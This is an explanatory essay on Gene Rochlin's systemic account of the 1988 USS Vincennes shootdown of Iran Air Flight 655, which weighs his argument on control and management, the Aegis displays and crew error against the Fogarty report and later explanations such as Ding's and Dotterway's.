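# Gene Rochlin on the USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655: the shootdown as a failure of military control

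## What happened to Iran Air Flight 655, and who was Gene Rochlin?

Iran Air Flight 655 was a scheduled passenger flight from Bandar Abbas, on Iran's southern coast, to Dubai. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot it down with two missiles near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced combat system, which links radar, computers, displays and missiles to detect, track and engage aircraft and missiles. The Aegis tapes recorded an airliner climbing along its usual route, but the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending toward them.

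Most of what the public knows about those minutes comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led it. Fogarty found that the equipment had worked and that members of the crew had misread or misreported what it showed. Gene Rochlin, a physicist turned political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, read the same evidence and concluded that ship, crew, machines and command had failed together as one system.

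### The Gulf before the shootdown

Iran and Iraq were at war, and from 1984 both sides attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. The United States began escorting Kuwaiti tankers in 1987. On 17 May of that year, an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate USS Stark by mistake. Rochlin (1990) writes in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* that the Stark's crew had failed to treat the approaching aircraft as potentially hostile or ready their missile defences.

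The Navy then gave its captains in the Gulf revised rules of engagement. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Fogarty report that under these rules captains did not have to be shot at before responding and had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships. A notice to airmen told pilots in the region to monitor the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves.

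The Vincennes arrived in late May 1988 after a short-notice deployment, with no combat experience. In the following weeks Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. American intelligence warned of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and standing orders required crews to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy" until they had identified it.

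### What Aegis did and what the crew did

Captain William Rogers III commanded from the combat information center (CIC), the room in a warship where sensor data are gathered and officers direct the fight. A tactical action officer beside him ran the battle against surface vessels. Rogers relied on a senior officer with the radio call sign "Golf Whiskey" to tell him what was happening in the air, and considered him his best officer in air warfare. Further down the chain, the identification supervisor worked out what each contact was, and the tactical information coordinator reported it over the ship's internal voice circuit. The anti-air warfare coordinator, also further down the chain, prepared the missiles. He had not finished qualifying for that post, and Rogers had shifted much of its authority to Golf Whiskey.

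Aegis detected and tracked aircraft automatically. Its radar measured each aircraft's position, course, speed and height, and its computers assigned a track number and shared the data with other ships by data link. It also sent automatic IFF ("identification, friend or foe") queries, which an aircraft's transponder answers with a coded radio signal. Iranian F-14s had been using Mode II, code 1100. Flight 655 used Mode III, the civil aviation mode, with code 6760. A Mode II reply pointed to a warplane, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III as well, so a Mode III reply did not prove that an aircraft was civilian.

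The crew had to identify the aircraft themselves. Crowe noted that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, and the radar operators could not tell a large contact from a small one. Aegis did have some automatic rules, including one that marked unidentified contacts as assumed enemies if they flew at between 1,150 and 2,200 knots, but even the lower limit was about three times the airliner's speed. The label "F-14" therefore came from the crew, and an operator typed it onto the large display by hand.

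Only the captain and the tactical action officer could release weapons. Before the ship could fire a missile, the anti-air warfare coordinator also had to select the weapon, and a missile operator had to press a button authorising the launch. Aegis could guide a missile to the aircraft, but on 3 July it did not choose the aircraft as a target or start the attack.

### The seven minutes

The times below are Iranian local time, three and a half hours ahead of the "Z" time (Greenwich time) in the Fogarty report.

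At about 07:00 the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery reported armed Iranian speedboats approaching a Pakistani merchant ship. The destroyer squadron commander sent the Vincennes to investigate at 07:42, and at 09:45 one of the boats fired towards the cruiser's helicopter. Both warships closed in at high speed. Two boats turned towards them, Rogers asked for permission to engage, and at 10:13 the ships opened fire. The pursuit took the Vincennes into Iranian territorial waters, a fact that the first public version of the report left out.

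Flight 655 took off at 10:17, 27 minutes late. The cruiser's radar detected it over the runway, 47 nautical miles away, and the system recorded a Mode III transponder code, 6760. An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as the orders required. The identification supervisor checked a list of commercial flights but missed Flight 655. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the Navy's chief historian, attributes this partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the late departure.

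At **10:19**, the Vincennes began sending radio warnings on the military distress frequency, and a minute later on the civil one. Investigators counted nine warnings to the aircraft, five on the military frequency and four on the civil one, the last of them from another ship. Nobody answered. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency because he was busy with the climb and with two sets of air traffic controllers. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing. No one called on the controllers' frequencies, because each American ship in the Gulf had only one radio for the civil band, and retuning it could take an hour.

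At **10:20**, the identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply, code 1100, on his console and announced a possible F-14. The signal was probably real but did not come from the airliner. His IFF console picked up replies from a fixed area, which did not follow the aircraft he had selected. He had left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The weather that morning carried radio signals unusually far, so a reply from a military aircraft parked at the airfield could have reached the ship. In the same minute, one of the cruiser's two guns jammed. The tactical action officer put the ship into a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment flew across the CIC.

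At **10:21**, with the contact 28 miles away, Golf Whiskey told the regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that an F-14 was inbound and the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the plane turned away. Less agreed, but told the ship to warn the plane first. He had no radar data of his own to check the claim. Around then, an officer in the CIC who was watching the contact climb jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

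At **10:22**, the aircraft came within 20 miles of the ship. Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected none of the radar emissions that an F-14 might give off. Instead, he ordered the crew to point a fire-control radar, which guides missiles, at the aircraft. A fighter would have had a receiver to warn its pilot, who might then have turned away, but airliners do not normally carry one. According to the tapes, the cruiser's system did not assign a fire-control radar to the aircraft until after Rogers had turned the firing key.

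**10:23.** The frigate USS Sides, some 18 miles from the Vincennes, sent the last civil warning. Its captain, David Carlson, had been following the same contact and judged it no threat. According to Cox, Carlson assumed that the cruiser had better information and did not pass on his assessment. In the CIC of the Vincennes, Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at roughly 10:23:45. Then the tactical information coordinator began to report that it was descending and speeding up. He repeated this at every gap on the circuit, and by the end he was shouting. Golf Whiskey passed the reports to Rogers as fact without checking the altitude on his own console.

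Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05, about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat and 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The missiles left at 10:24:22, and the first struck the airliner 21 seconds later, eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet.

The tapes also show which buttons the operators pressed during the last two minutes. The missile operator asked the system more than twenty times to assign a guidance radar to the target, but it assigned none because the coordinator had not completed the authorisation. When prompted to select a weapon, the coordinator pressed "engage" four times instead. He pressed the right button three seconds after Rogers had turned the key. The missile operator then asked him to confirm the order aloud, and pressed "firing authorize" at 10:24:19. This clumsy sequence is hard to reconcile with the idea that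 the machine acted ahead of its crew.

### The tapes and the crew's reports

Couriers took the cruiser's data tapes to a Navy laboratory in Virginia, where analysts said the tapes were as good as any they had worked with. Testimony from the USS Sides and separate intelligence matched the tapes on the airliner's climb and its Mode III signal. That evening the Vincennes sent its account up the chain of command. The table compares the tapes with that message and the crew's testimony.

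| | Ship's tapes | Crew's account |
|---|---|---|
| Height near launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Path | inside the airway, about 3 miles west of its centre line | veering towards the Montgomery, into an attack position |

One of the wrong altitudes, 7,800 feet, was the height of the falling wreck about 33 seconds after the missile hit. Fogarty concluded that at least one man had remembered it as the airliner's height in flight. That cannot explain the reports before the launch that the plane was descending. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have confused range with altitude on his screen, or called out shrinking ranges that others took for heights, but neither suggestion could be proved. Analysts also could not recover from the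 tapes what Rogers, Golf Whiskey and the tactical action officer had called up on their own displays.

### What the Navy concluded

Fogarty took formal testimony in Bahrain from 13 to 19 July and delivered the report on 28 July. The tapes and the witnesses disagreed, so he asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. He wrote, based on their advice, that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". He called the distortion "scenario fulfillment". The false Mode II report had persuaded the tactical information coordinator that the contact was an F-14, and the coordinator then appears to have unknowingly distorted later evidence to fit an attack he already expected. This explanation is an inference from the disagreement between tapes and witnesses and from general research on combat stress. The medical team reached Bahrain only after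 the hearings had closed.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed as designed, and that if Rogers had relied on its data alone, he "might not have engaged". Fogarty still asked the Navy to consider adding altitude to the large displays, and to find a way to make the IFF console follow the selected aircraft.

Fogarty judged that Captain Rogers had acted prudently given the information and time he had, and that no one in the Navy had been negligent or culpable. He thought Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly over a gun battle, and Crowe gave Iran the main share. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last false report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since an unidentified aircraft closing on the ship would have counted as a threat anyway.

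Crist gave one officer a letter of censure, the mildest sort of reprimand. Crowe advised against it and the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn, so nobody aboard was punished. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit, which Cox describes as an end-of-tour award. Rochlin, relying on a Washington Post report of April 1990, connects the medal with the day of the shootdown, and adds that the weapons officer was decorated too and that the citations did not mention the airliner. Rochlin's larger complaint was that an inquiry into one captain's culpability could not explain how so much false information had reached him.

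### Rochlin and his paper

Rochlin earned a doctorate in physics at the University of Chicago in 1966 and retrained in political science in the mid-1970s. His professional page, *Gene I. Rochlin*, lists work on energy policy, nuclear power, air traffic control and the ways complex technologies fail. His time aboard American aircraft carriers gave him an unusual advantage for an academic studying the Vincennes. He had watched crews during training and combat exercises in rooms much like the cruiser's combat information center (CIC).

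That access came through a Berkeley group that Rochlin ran with the political scientist Todd La Porte and the organisational researcher Karlene Roberts. The group studied an electricity grid, air traffic control and carrier flight decks (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*). All three did dangerous, complicated work every day and almost never had a serious failure. The group wanted to know how, and its approach became known as research on high-reliability organisations. Part of Rochlin's answer, in *The Case for Experiential Knowledge* (1989), was that such organisations depend on knowledge people gain by running the system themselves.

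The other school Rochlin drew on was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are so complex, and their parts so "tightly coupled", that small faults will occasionally combine and spread faster than anyone can stop them, so accidents are to be expected however careful the staff are. Rochlin used the idea of tight coupling to explain why mistakes in modern command systems are hard to contain. His example of a crew that copes came from what he had seen on the carriers.

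Rochlin prepared the paper for a NATO-sponsored workshop on large technical systems, held in Berkeley on 17–21 October 1989. The university's Institute of Governmental Studies issued it as Working Paper 90-27, dated 14 June 1990. The workshop's proceedings, *Social Responses to Large Technical Systems* (La Porte, 1991), included it as a chapter under the same title, with the subtitle "Complex, Large-scale Military Systems and the Failure of Control".

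Kluwer Academic of Dordrecht published La Porte's 190-page volume, but the catalogue entry for the electronic edition lists Springer as the publisher. That entry gives the subtitle as "Control or Anticipation", while a library record has "control or adaptation". The first is probably right, since the workshop's title also ended in "Anticipation". Rochlin reworked the case in chapter 9 of *Trapped in the Net* (Princeton, 1997), his book on the unplanned consequences of computerisation.

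## Why did Rochlin blame the whole system and not the crew?

### The question that the inquiry asked

Rochlin began by criticizing Navy procedure. By long tradition, the Navy holds a commanding officer responsible for everything that happens aboard, and hearing boards often judge a decision by what their members would have done with the same information. Fogarty's board therefore asked whether Captain Rogers was justified in firing. Rochlin thought the better questions were how the situation had become so bad and why the information reaching Rogers was so inaccurate. He granted that Fogarty had looked into both questions, but not deeply enough to answer them.

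Once the Navy had cleared the crew, most officials and journalists turned from individual conduct to international politics. They reasoned that because nobody had been negligent and the equipment had worked, the deaths must have been a misfortune of the Iran–Iraq war. Rochlin was interested in what they had overlooked, which was how people, procedures and machines worked together on the ship. He also set aside the dispute over Iran's share of the blame, because it could not explain how a possible tragedy had become an actual one.

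Rochlin was a little wary of the phrase "systemic failure" because some readers would take it to mean that the whole Navy had failed, when he mostly meant the ship. But the ship was part of the Gulf command, which was part of larger fleet and area commands, and he did not think anyone could understand the ship apart from them. The "system" in his argument therefore has no clear boundary, which makes some of his claims hard to test.

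### Control and management

Rochlin took his central distinction, between control and management, from Martin Landau, a Berkeley political scientist who studied how organisations make and catch mistakes. Circumstances rarely repeat exactly, so to act on what it knows, an organisation needs a model that predicts what will happen next. **Control** is possible when the model covers every variation and the information is correct. People feed the information into the model, compare the predicted outcome with the one they want, and adjust their actions to keep events on course. Under **management**, people accept that some uncertainty will always remain, so they start with a rough model and correct it as events unfold.

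Most of Rochlin's everyday examples of management come from sport: a baseball outfielder drifting back under a fly ball, a goalkeeper watching an attack develop, a batsman guarding a wicket. His military example is a commander who moves troops as the battle changes. All of them must act before they know the outcome.

Landau and Chisholm (1988) use American football to make a similar point in *The arrogance of optimism*. A coach's game plan is a theory of how to win, but nobody can predict exactly what the opponents will do, so each play comes with rules for changing it on the field. Afterwards the coaches study film of the plays that worked as well as those that failed. Landau and Chisholm wanted public organisations to look for their own faults in the same way, and to pay for duplicate checks even when they look wasteful. In their example, a chief petty officer on a nuclear-powered ship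 complained that nobody trusted him. His supervisor replied that everyone makes mistakes, but that two or more attentive and knowledgeable people will almost never make the same one at the same time.

Rochlin worried that modern weapons tempt commanders to try to control what they can only manage. He saw earlier versions of this temptation in Hitler's attempts to run the front himself and in American "over-control" in Vietnam. Supersonic aircraft and fast missiles leave a distant headquarters too little time to direct a fight, yet commanders were building powerful central command posts with direct links to the smallest units. Those links also tightened the coupling that he believed made mistakes hard to contain.

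### The script and the "bubble"

According to Rochlin, the crew of the Vincennes had trained to operate an elaborate system of control and expected uncertainty to come from an enemy trying to deceive their sensors. On 3 July it came from an ordinary airliner, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared, and confusion in their own combat information center (CIC). They had no time to think of other explanations for the contact and had not been trained to do so quickly, so they reacted to a threat "within the script they were already playing". Fogarty had described much the same behaviour as scenario fulfillment and attributed it largely to stress. Rochlin thought it was to be expected from a crew the Navy had trained to follow a script.

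He contrasted this with what he had seen on aircraft carriers. A carrier's officers have to coordinate defence against aircraft, surface ships and submarines, as well as the carrier's own attacks. The tactical action officer takes in reports from many sources, judges the threat, and forms a mental picture of where everything is and how the situation is changing. Sailors call keeping this picture in mind "having the bubble". The ship's technical systems are there mainly to supply information for it.

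Rochlin found little sign in the record of the Fogarty inquiry that anyone on the Vincennes had been forming such a picture. He concluded that the roles had reversed. The computer-operated missile system had become primary, the tactical action officer had become "an input, not an integrator", and the captain had become "an authority rather than an expert", who mainly decided whether to let the system fire.

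General Crist's comments, printed with the U.S. Department of Defense report, partly support this. Rogers did not usually read the console in front of him, because he thought his operators were better trained to do it. His display stayed on the speedboats. He also practised "command by negation", in which subordinates go ahead unless the captain objects, and Crist thought this made him depend on them even more.

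It is less clear that Aegis was the reason. Crist thought, with hindsight, that Rogers had removed a double check on the operators' reports when he made Golf Whiskey his adviser and left an inexperienced man as anti-air warfare coordinator. A captain with the same equipment could have kept the usual arrangement. Rochlin also confuses the two posts. He writes that Rogers relied on a new and weak coordinator for the air battle, but Rogers was listening to Golf Whiskey, who was fully qualified and had served aboard for five years. Inexperience cannot explain why that officer failed to look at the altitude on his own console.

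A second opinion would have helped only if it had been independent. Three other men in the CIC supported the tactical information coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but Admiral Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that view separately. The supervisor's reasoning that two people rarely make the same mistake does not apply when one has just heard the other shouting it over the circuit.

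Rochlin's sources also weaken his evidence about the "bubble." He acknowledged that he had never watched a carrier crew in combat. For the cruiser, he relied on the record of an inquiry that he thought had addressed the wrong question. A board trying to determine whether the captain was justified might not have asked how his officers put their picture together, so the lack of such an account in its record is weak evidence that they had no shared picture.

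### The frigate with simpler equipment

Rochlin drew evidence from a second ship, the frigate Sides, which had followed the same aircraft with less sophisticated equipment. According to Rochlin, its crew were free to consider different explanations of what the aircraft was. They accepted it as a civil airliner and turned to other things just before the Vincennes fired. He wrote that the high-technology system had failed to identify the aircraft correctly "in precisely the same circumstances" in which the low-technology one had succeeded.

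The testimony Fogarty collected is messier. At about 10:18, the tactical action officer of the Sides ordered the crew to lock a fire-control radar on to the aircraft, and the ship sent a "weapons on target" message by data link. So the crew of the Sides also began by treating the airliner as a possible target. Their memories were not especially accurate either. The same officer recalled the aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas at about 10,000 feet and 400 knots, while the Vincennes's system had it at 2,500 feet and 232 knots at that stage.

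Two operators on the Sides came close to identifying the aircraft correctly. One read an altitude of 7,000 feet and a Mode III code, and decided it was an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. The other recalled that they had both reported this to the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it.

The frigate's captain, David Carlson, gave different reasons for judging the aircraft harmless: how close its course would bring it to his ship, what an F-14 could do against a ship, the absence of radar emissions, and what had happened on earlier occasions. None of these required him to know that it was an airliner, and he could have reached the same judgment about an F-14. So, at least for the captain, the "correct identification" that Rochlin credits to the frigate was a correct judgment of how dangerous the aircraft was.

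The two ships were also in different situations. The airliner was flying straight towards the Vincennes but across the path of the Sides. The Vincennes was fighting speedboats with one of its guns jammed, while the Sides was passing through the strait. Rogers had already taken tactical command of the frigate Montgomery, and during the same few minutes he was ordered to take control of the Sides as well. The Montgomery was also in the gun battle and might have made a better comparison, but it never picked up the airliner on radar.

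Carlson pointed to the cruiser's past behavior. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* describes his article for the naval magazine *Proceedings*. He wrote that the ship had earned the nickname "Robo Cruiser" and that, after watching it for a month, he had concluded that restraint "was not her long suit". If he was right, the two ships may have behaved differently because of their captains as much as their computers.

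Rochlin granted some of this. He wrote that the Sides was a less valuable and less attractive target, under less pressure to act as part of the Gulf's air defences. He suggested that Rogers felt more threatened partly because he knew what his ship had cost and what others expected of it. Rochlin saw such pressures as part of the system, which is a reasonable defence of his broad claim that machines, people and expectations failed together. But his narrower claim, that equipment built for control kept the crew from considering other explanations, still relies on comparing two ships that differed in many ways.

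### Two kinds of error

"Pilot error" and "operator error" seemed to Rochlin to cover too many different things. Again following Landau's terminology, he divided them into two types:

- A **Type I** error is overlooking, ignoring or misunderstanding information about something that people could have anticipated. His example is the frigate Stark, whose captain did not put the ship on proper alert when an Iraqi aircraft approached.
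- A **Type II** error is accepting information that is false, misleading or irrelevant, or reading one's own beliefs into a situation. Rochlin thought that the actions of the Vincennes might well belong here.

These labels can confuse readers who know them from statistics, where a Type I error is rejecting a true "null hypothesis" (the starting assumption) and a Type II error is failing to reject a false one. If the starting assumption is "this aircraft is no threat", the Vincennes made a Type I error and the Stark a Type II error, the reverse of Rochlin's labels. His labels fit if the starting assumption is "this aircraft is a threat", which is close to the Navy's order to treat aircraft from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy".

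A captain in the Gulf had strong reasons to fear repeating the Stark's error. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Room for Error in Navy’s Mission*, the attack on the Stark killed 37 American sailors, and the Navy forced out its captain, Glenn Brindel, after a board of inquiry found his inaction unacceptable. Rochlin pointed out that the Vincennes had not repeated any of the Stark's failings, since its crew were suspicious and ready to fight. He thought they were weighed down by the memory of what a serious failure could lead to.

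Rochlin argued that complex equipment turns errors of the first type, in which an operator misses a warning, into errors of the second, in which the operator accepts a false picture. Designers add backup parts and spend heavily on reliability, so everyone expects faults to be rare. Operators then get little practice recognising the signs that something is wrong. When a fault or an odd reading does appear, they struggle to separate what the equipment is showing from what they already believe. The equipment's complexity also makes it harder to work out what has gone wrong, or whether anything has.

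The false Mode II report fits this well, since the identification supervisor apparently mistook another aircraft's signal for the airliner's. The altitude reports fit badly because the consoles showed the correct height as a plain number, and Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown Golf Whiskey that it was increasing. In that case the crew ignored good information and also believed bad information, so the Vincennes does not fit neatly into either type.

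Rochlin also borrowed a distinction between an "error" and a "mistake" from the organisational psychologist Karl Weick. In Weick's terms, someone who strays from a prescribed course makes an error and deserves blame, while someone who misunderstands or misidentifies something makes a mistake. This helps explain how Rochlin could say the crew had been badly wrong without making them the main culprits. He thought that accidents caused by a system's design were becoming more common, and that officials often blamed them on human error because nobody wanted to admit the real cause. He wrote that the operators in such accidents have "only the illusion that they are in control of events".

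### Stress and the claim that Aegis worked

Rochlin agreed that the crew were under stress, but he denied that this explained or excused the shootdown. Confusion, uncertainty and danger are normal in battle, and he saw no evidence that the Vincennes faced more of them than a warship should expect fighting in unfamiliar waters. A ship that cannot work properly in those conditions has failed as a weapon system, however well its missiles and electronics perform. He added that such systems are more dangerous to their users than to their enemies.

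Crowe drew the opposite lesson from the same conditions. He wrote that combat never goes flawlessly and that nobody can double-check every report during a fight, so senior officers must rely on their teams. The two men were partly answering different questions. Crowe was deciding whether to punish officers, so the pressure they were under was relevant. Rochlin was asking whether the ship was fit for its work, and a designer has to expect that pressure. Crist came close to Rochlin's position when he proposed that the Navy study how peak overload and stress affect the people in its battle simulations.

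This is also why Rochlin called the statement that Aegis had worked correctly "perhaps the most misleading statement of all". He compared it to saying that an operation was a success but the patient died. On this view, the combination of people, organisation and machines has failed if it produces the wrong outcome. Whether a person or a component was the immediate cause is a detail, though Rochlin admitted that it was an important one.

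Under his standard, every wrong outcome counts as a failure of the system, so the system failed on 3 July by definition, which gives no guidance on what to repair. Landau and Chisholm held that every organisation makes mistakes, so a single mistake cannot show that a ship was badly designed. Rochlin's more useful claim is that the ship's structure left the crew unable to avoid their mistake or recover from it. He presented that as something the Navy still had to investigate.

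### Would it have happened without Aegis?

Rochlin wrote that without Aegis "it is possible" that the shootdown would never have occurred. He may have meant that Aegis affected where the Navy sent the ship. The Vincennes was designed to defend carrier groups in the open ocean. In a narrow strait, Rochlin argued, ship-handling and gunnery mattered more than advanced electronics, and the billion-dollar cruiser was little better than a destroyer at protecting itself from mines and speedboats. Crowe explained that the Navy wanted an Aegis ship there because of Iran's Silkworm missiles, which could be launched from the shore at a few minutes' notice and reach a ship in seconds. Aegis was therefore part of the chain of events because it was the reason the Vincennes was in the strait, but this does not show that it affected the crew's judgment.

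An incident on 18 April 1988 counts against the stronger reading, that a crew with older equipment would have held their fire. During a battle in the same waters, the cruiser Wainwright, which did not have Aegis, fired missiles at an Iranian F-4 fighter that had ignored repeated warnings and kept approaching. The crew had not misidentified the aircraft, but its silence and its approach were enough to make them fire. Flight 655 also kept approaching without answering warnings.

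Crowe thought that the F-14 label and the report of a descent had made little difference to the decision Rogers faced. He also blamed geography for the lack of time, because the long range of the Aegis radar normally gives a crew longer to think, but not when the airfield is so close. Rochlin could answer that the decision to put the ship there was also part of the system. But he called it "possible" that a different combat system would have saved the airliner, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

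### Faster weapons with fewer restraints

Rochlin thought the Vincennes was an early example of a wider problem. His other examples were the American command bunkers under Cheyenne Mountain, radar aircraft over Western Europe and the forward command posts on both sides of the border between East and West Germany. He believed such systems were becoming larger, more rigid and more overloaded with information every year, while their makers promised that better training would remove the remaining errors.

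Governments had made what Rochlin called almost heroic efforts to prevent a mistaken nuclear launch, and had also worried about whether the weapons would fire when needed. They had studied both kinds of failure because the consequences of either were obvious. For conventional weapons, he wrote, such study had rarely gone beyond training and testing individuals, especially commanders. Yet air-defence systems such as Aegis, and the missile defences then planned under the Strategic Defense Initiative, might have to react even faster than nuclear forces. Most would also lack the layers of restraint that longer decision times and the fear of nuclear war had produced.

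Rochlin widened the argument in *Trapped in the Net*. Salon's article about the book, *Little crashes lead to big crashes* (1997), describes his idea of "slack consumption", an accelerating process in which computers and networks leave people less and less room to stop and refuse. In an office, the result may be only an unanswered e-mail. He was concerned with places such as an air traffic control centre in a thunderstorm or a warship under attack, where the demands could exceed what people can handle.

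## Does the evidence support Rochlin's explanation?

Three other explanations compete with Rochlin's. Some engineers and later scholars blame the design of the consoles. Fogarty and several psychologists pointed to the effect of stress on the crew, while a fellow captain and Newsweek blamed the captain himself. The evidence on design and stress mostly fills gaps in Rochlin's account, but the case against the captain is harder to reconcile with it.

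### The missing altitude indicator

An operator in the CIC could read an aircraft's altitude on a small screen at his console, but the screen did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, he had to compare readings taken at different times, either in his head, on paper or with a calculator. The large displays in front of the captain could not show current altitudes.

The ship's tapes show that the system had the airliner at 10,000 feet when it was 20 miles away and at 11,230 feet when it was 16 miles away. The plane had gained 1,230 feet in about 40 seconds, so it was climbing at roughly 1,900 feet a minute. An operator working this out during a gun battle could misremember the first altitude and get the wrong answer even after reading the second correctly. One man later recalled an altitude of 12,000 feet at 25 miles, when the system had 8,400. Anyone who remembered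 12,000 feet and then read 11,230 would have thought the plane had lost 770 feet.

The display made the mistake easier to make, but the mistake was avoidable because the correct altitudes were available. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, the ship's radio warnings gave heights of 4,000 feet at 10:19, 7,000 at 10:21 and 10,000 at 10:22, all of which agreed with the tapes. The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" had also noticed that the aircraft was climbing.

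General Crist expected Golf Whiskey to take a quick look at the console. That would have given him only the aircraft's altitude, but even this would have conflicted with the reports he was hearing. The tactical information coordinator recalled that the aircraft was at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, while the system showed it at 12,950 feet.

The crew had to identify the aircraft themselves, but some accounts overstate what Aegis did. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares military cadets with the general public, wrongly states that Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this identification.

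### Why the indicator was missing

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traced the problem to the 1970s, when the RCA Corporation was developing Aegis. Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at RCA, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, and few others on the project had such experience. Jaffe recalled "literally screaming" at his boss about it, but the system went to sea without the indicator.

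Ding blames the "waterfall" method of development, in which a contractor writes the requirements, designs the system, builds it, tests it and delivers it, in that order. Users have little say until the end, when changes are expensive. Jaffe said RCA sent its requirements document to the Navy, which came back for one meeting of a few hours.

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had also found problems with the testing. It published its report three weeks after the shootdown, but it had done the interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, so hindsight about Flight 655 cannot have shaped them. RCA's test site in New Jersey was on land and could not fire missiles, and the version tested there differed from the one on the ships. On the test ranges, threats came from a predictable area, and when other aircraft left, crews could tell that a test was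 about to start. They could therefore work out roughly when an attack would come, from where and of what type.

These findings do not show that better tests would have exposed the altitude problem. The Vincennes crew had trained amid ordinary air traffic at least once, in an exercise off the Philippines on 9 May 1988, when they had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft. But they did so mainly by using Mode IV, a military transponder signal that airliners do not send, so the exercise was poor practice for recognising Flight 655.

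Ding used the case to criticise both schools of accident research that Rochlin had drawn on, because they start their analysis after the Navy has put a system into service, when designers have already made the important decisions. Perrow's theory predicts accidents from interactions that nobody could have foreseen, yet Jaffe had foreseen the trouble with altitude. The high-reliability school focuses on the crew's skill and experience. Ding found some support for this in Newsweek's report that a senior tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen as a place to stick notes, but training could not add an indicator to finished software.

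The study compares the Vincennes with three other cases: the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, the collision of the destroyer John McCain in 2017, and the software that the US Air Force used in the Kabul airlift of 2021. For each, Ding asked which theory best fitted the sequence of events, using declassified documents, archived discussions among computer specialists, and interviews with contractors and officials. The comparison is the study's weak point, because all four cases are American and only the Kabul software was developed by a different method, in which programmers revised it repeatedly with its users. The account of the missing indicator also relies heavily on Jaffe's memory of an old dispute.

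Ding notes that the official report mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the contractor. The Pentagon did see the fault in the display, though. Admiral Crowe and Defense Secretary Carlucci visited a mock-up of the system, and Crowe then recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. He did not ask why RCA had left this out.

All this strengthens Rochlin's claim that officials blame operators for faults in design, and it gives engineers a specific fault to fix. But the missing indicator can explain only the last part of the incident. Crowe pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that Rogers already had permission to fire when he heard that the aircraft was descending.

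### Did the crew look up the wrong aircraft?

Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, proposed that some of the crew had seen a real descent, but of another aircraft. Dotterway, an Air Force captain, wrote this master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School and took much of the explanation from interviews with Rogers. It concerns track numbers, the labels that operators use to ask a combat system about an aircraft:

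1. At 10:17 the Vincennes gave the airliner the number 4474. The frigate Sides, which shared data with the cruiser by radio link, reported the same aircraft as 4131.
2. The Aegis computers recognised that both numbers meant one aircraft. They kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, and no alarm told the operators.
3. The destroyer Spruance, outside the Gulf, gave 4474 to an American A-6 attack plane. In Dotterway's account the A-6 was descending and speeding up as it checked in with a radar plane from the carrier Forrestal. Ding writes that it was landing on the carrier.
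4. The British warship Manchester joined the data link and passed on the A-6's track, so 4474 reappeared in the cruiser's computers with a new meaning.
5. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen. He answered that it was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

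The tapes support a good part of this. They record the change to 4131 at 10:18 and, at 10:21, the Manchester's report of a friendly strike aircraft, number 4474, over the Gulf of Oman. At 10:22 an operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and found an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. So at least one man did look at the wrong plane. But the captain's question and the answer come from Rogers's memory, and nobody has identified the operator who replied.

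Dotterway also plotted 18 altitudes that 12 crew members remembered. The ones close to the taped values formed a rising line, and the others formed a falling line. She concluded that the crew had been watching two aircraft.

This part of the argument is weak. Seven of the 18 heights are from 10:24, the minute the missiles hit. Two of the seven are 7,800 feet, and Fogarty had traced another man's memory of the same height to the falling wreck. Another of the seven came from an operator who said his console showed no altitudes and he had only heard about the drop. A console showing the A-6 would also have shown its distance as 110 miles, but all the distances in Dotterway's list are below 40 miles and fit the airliner.

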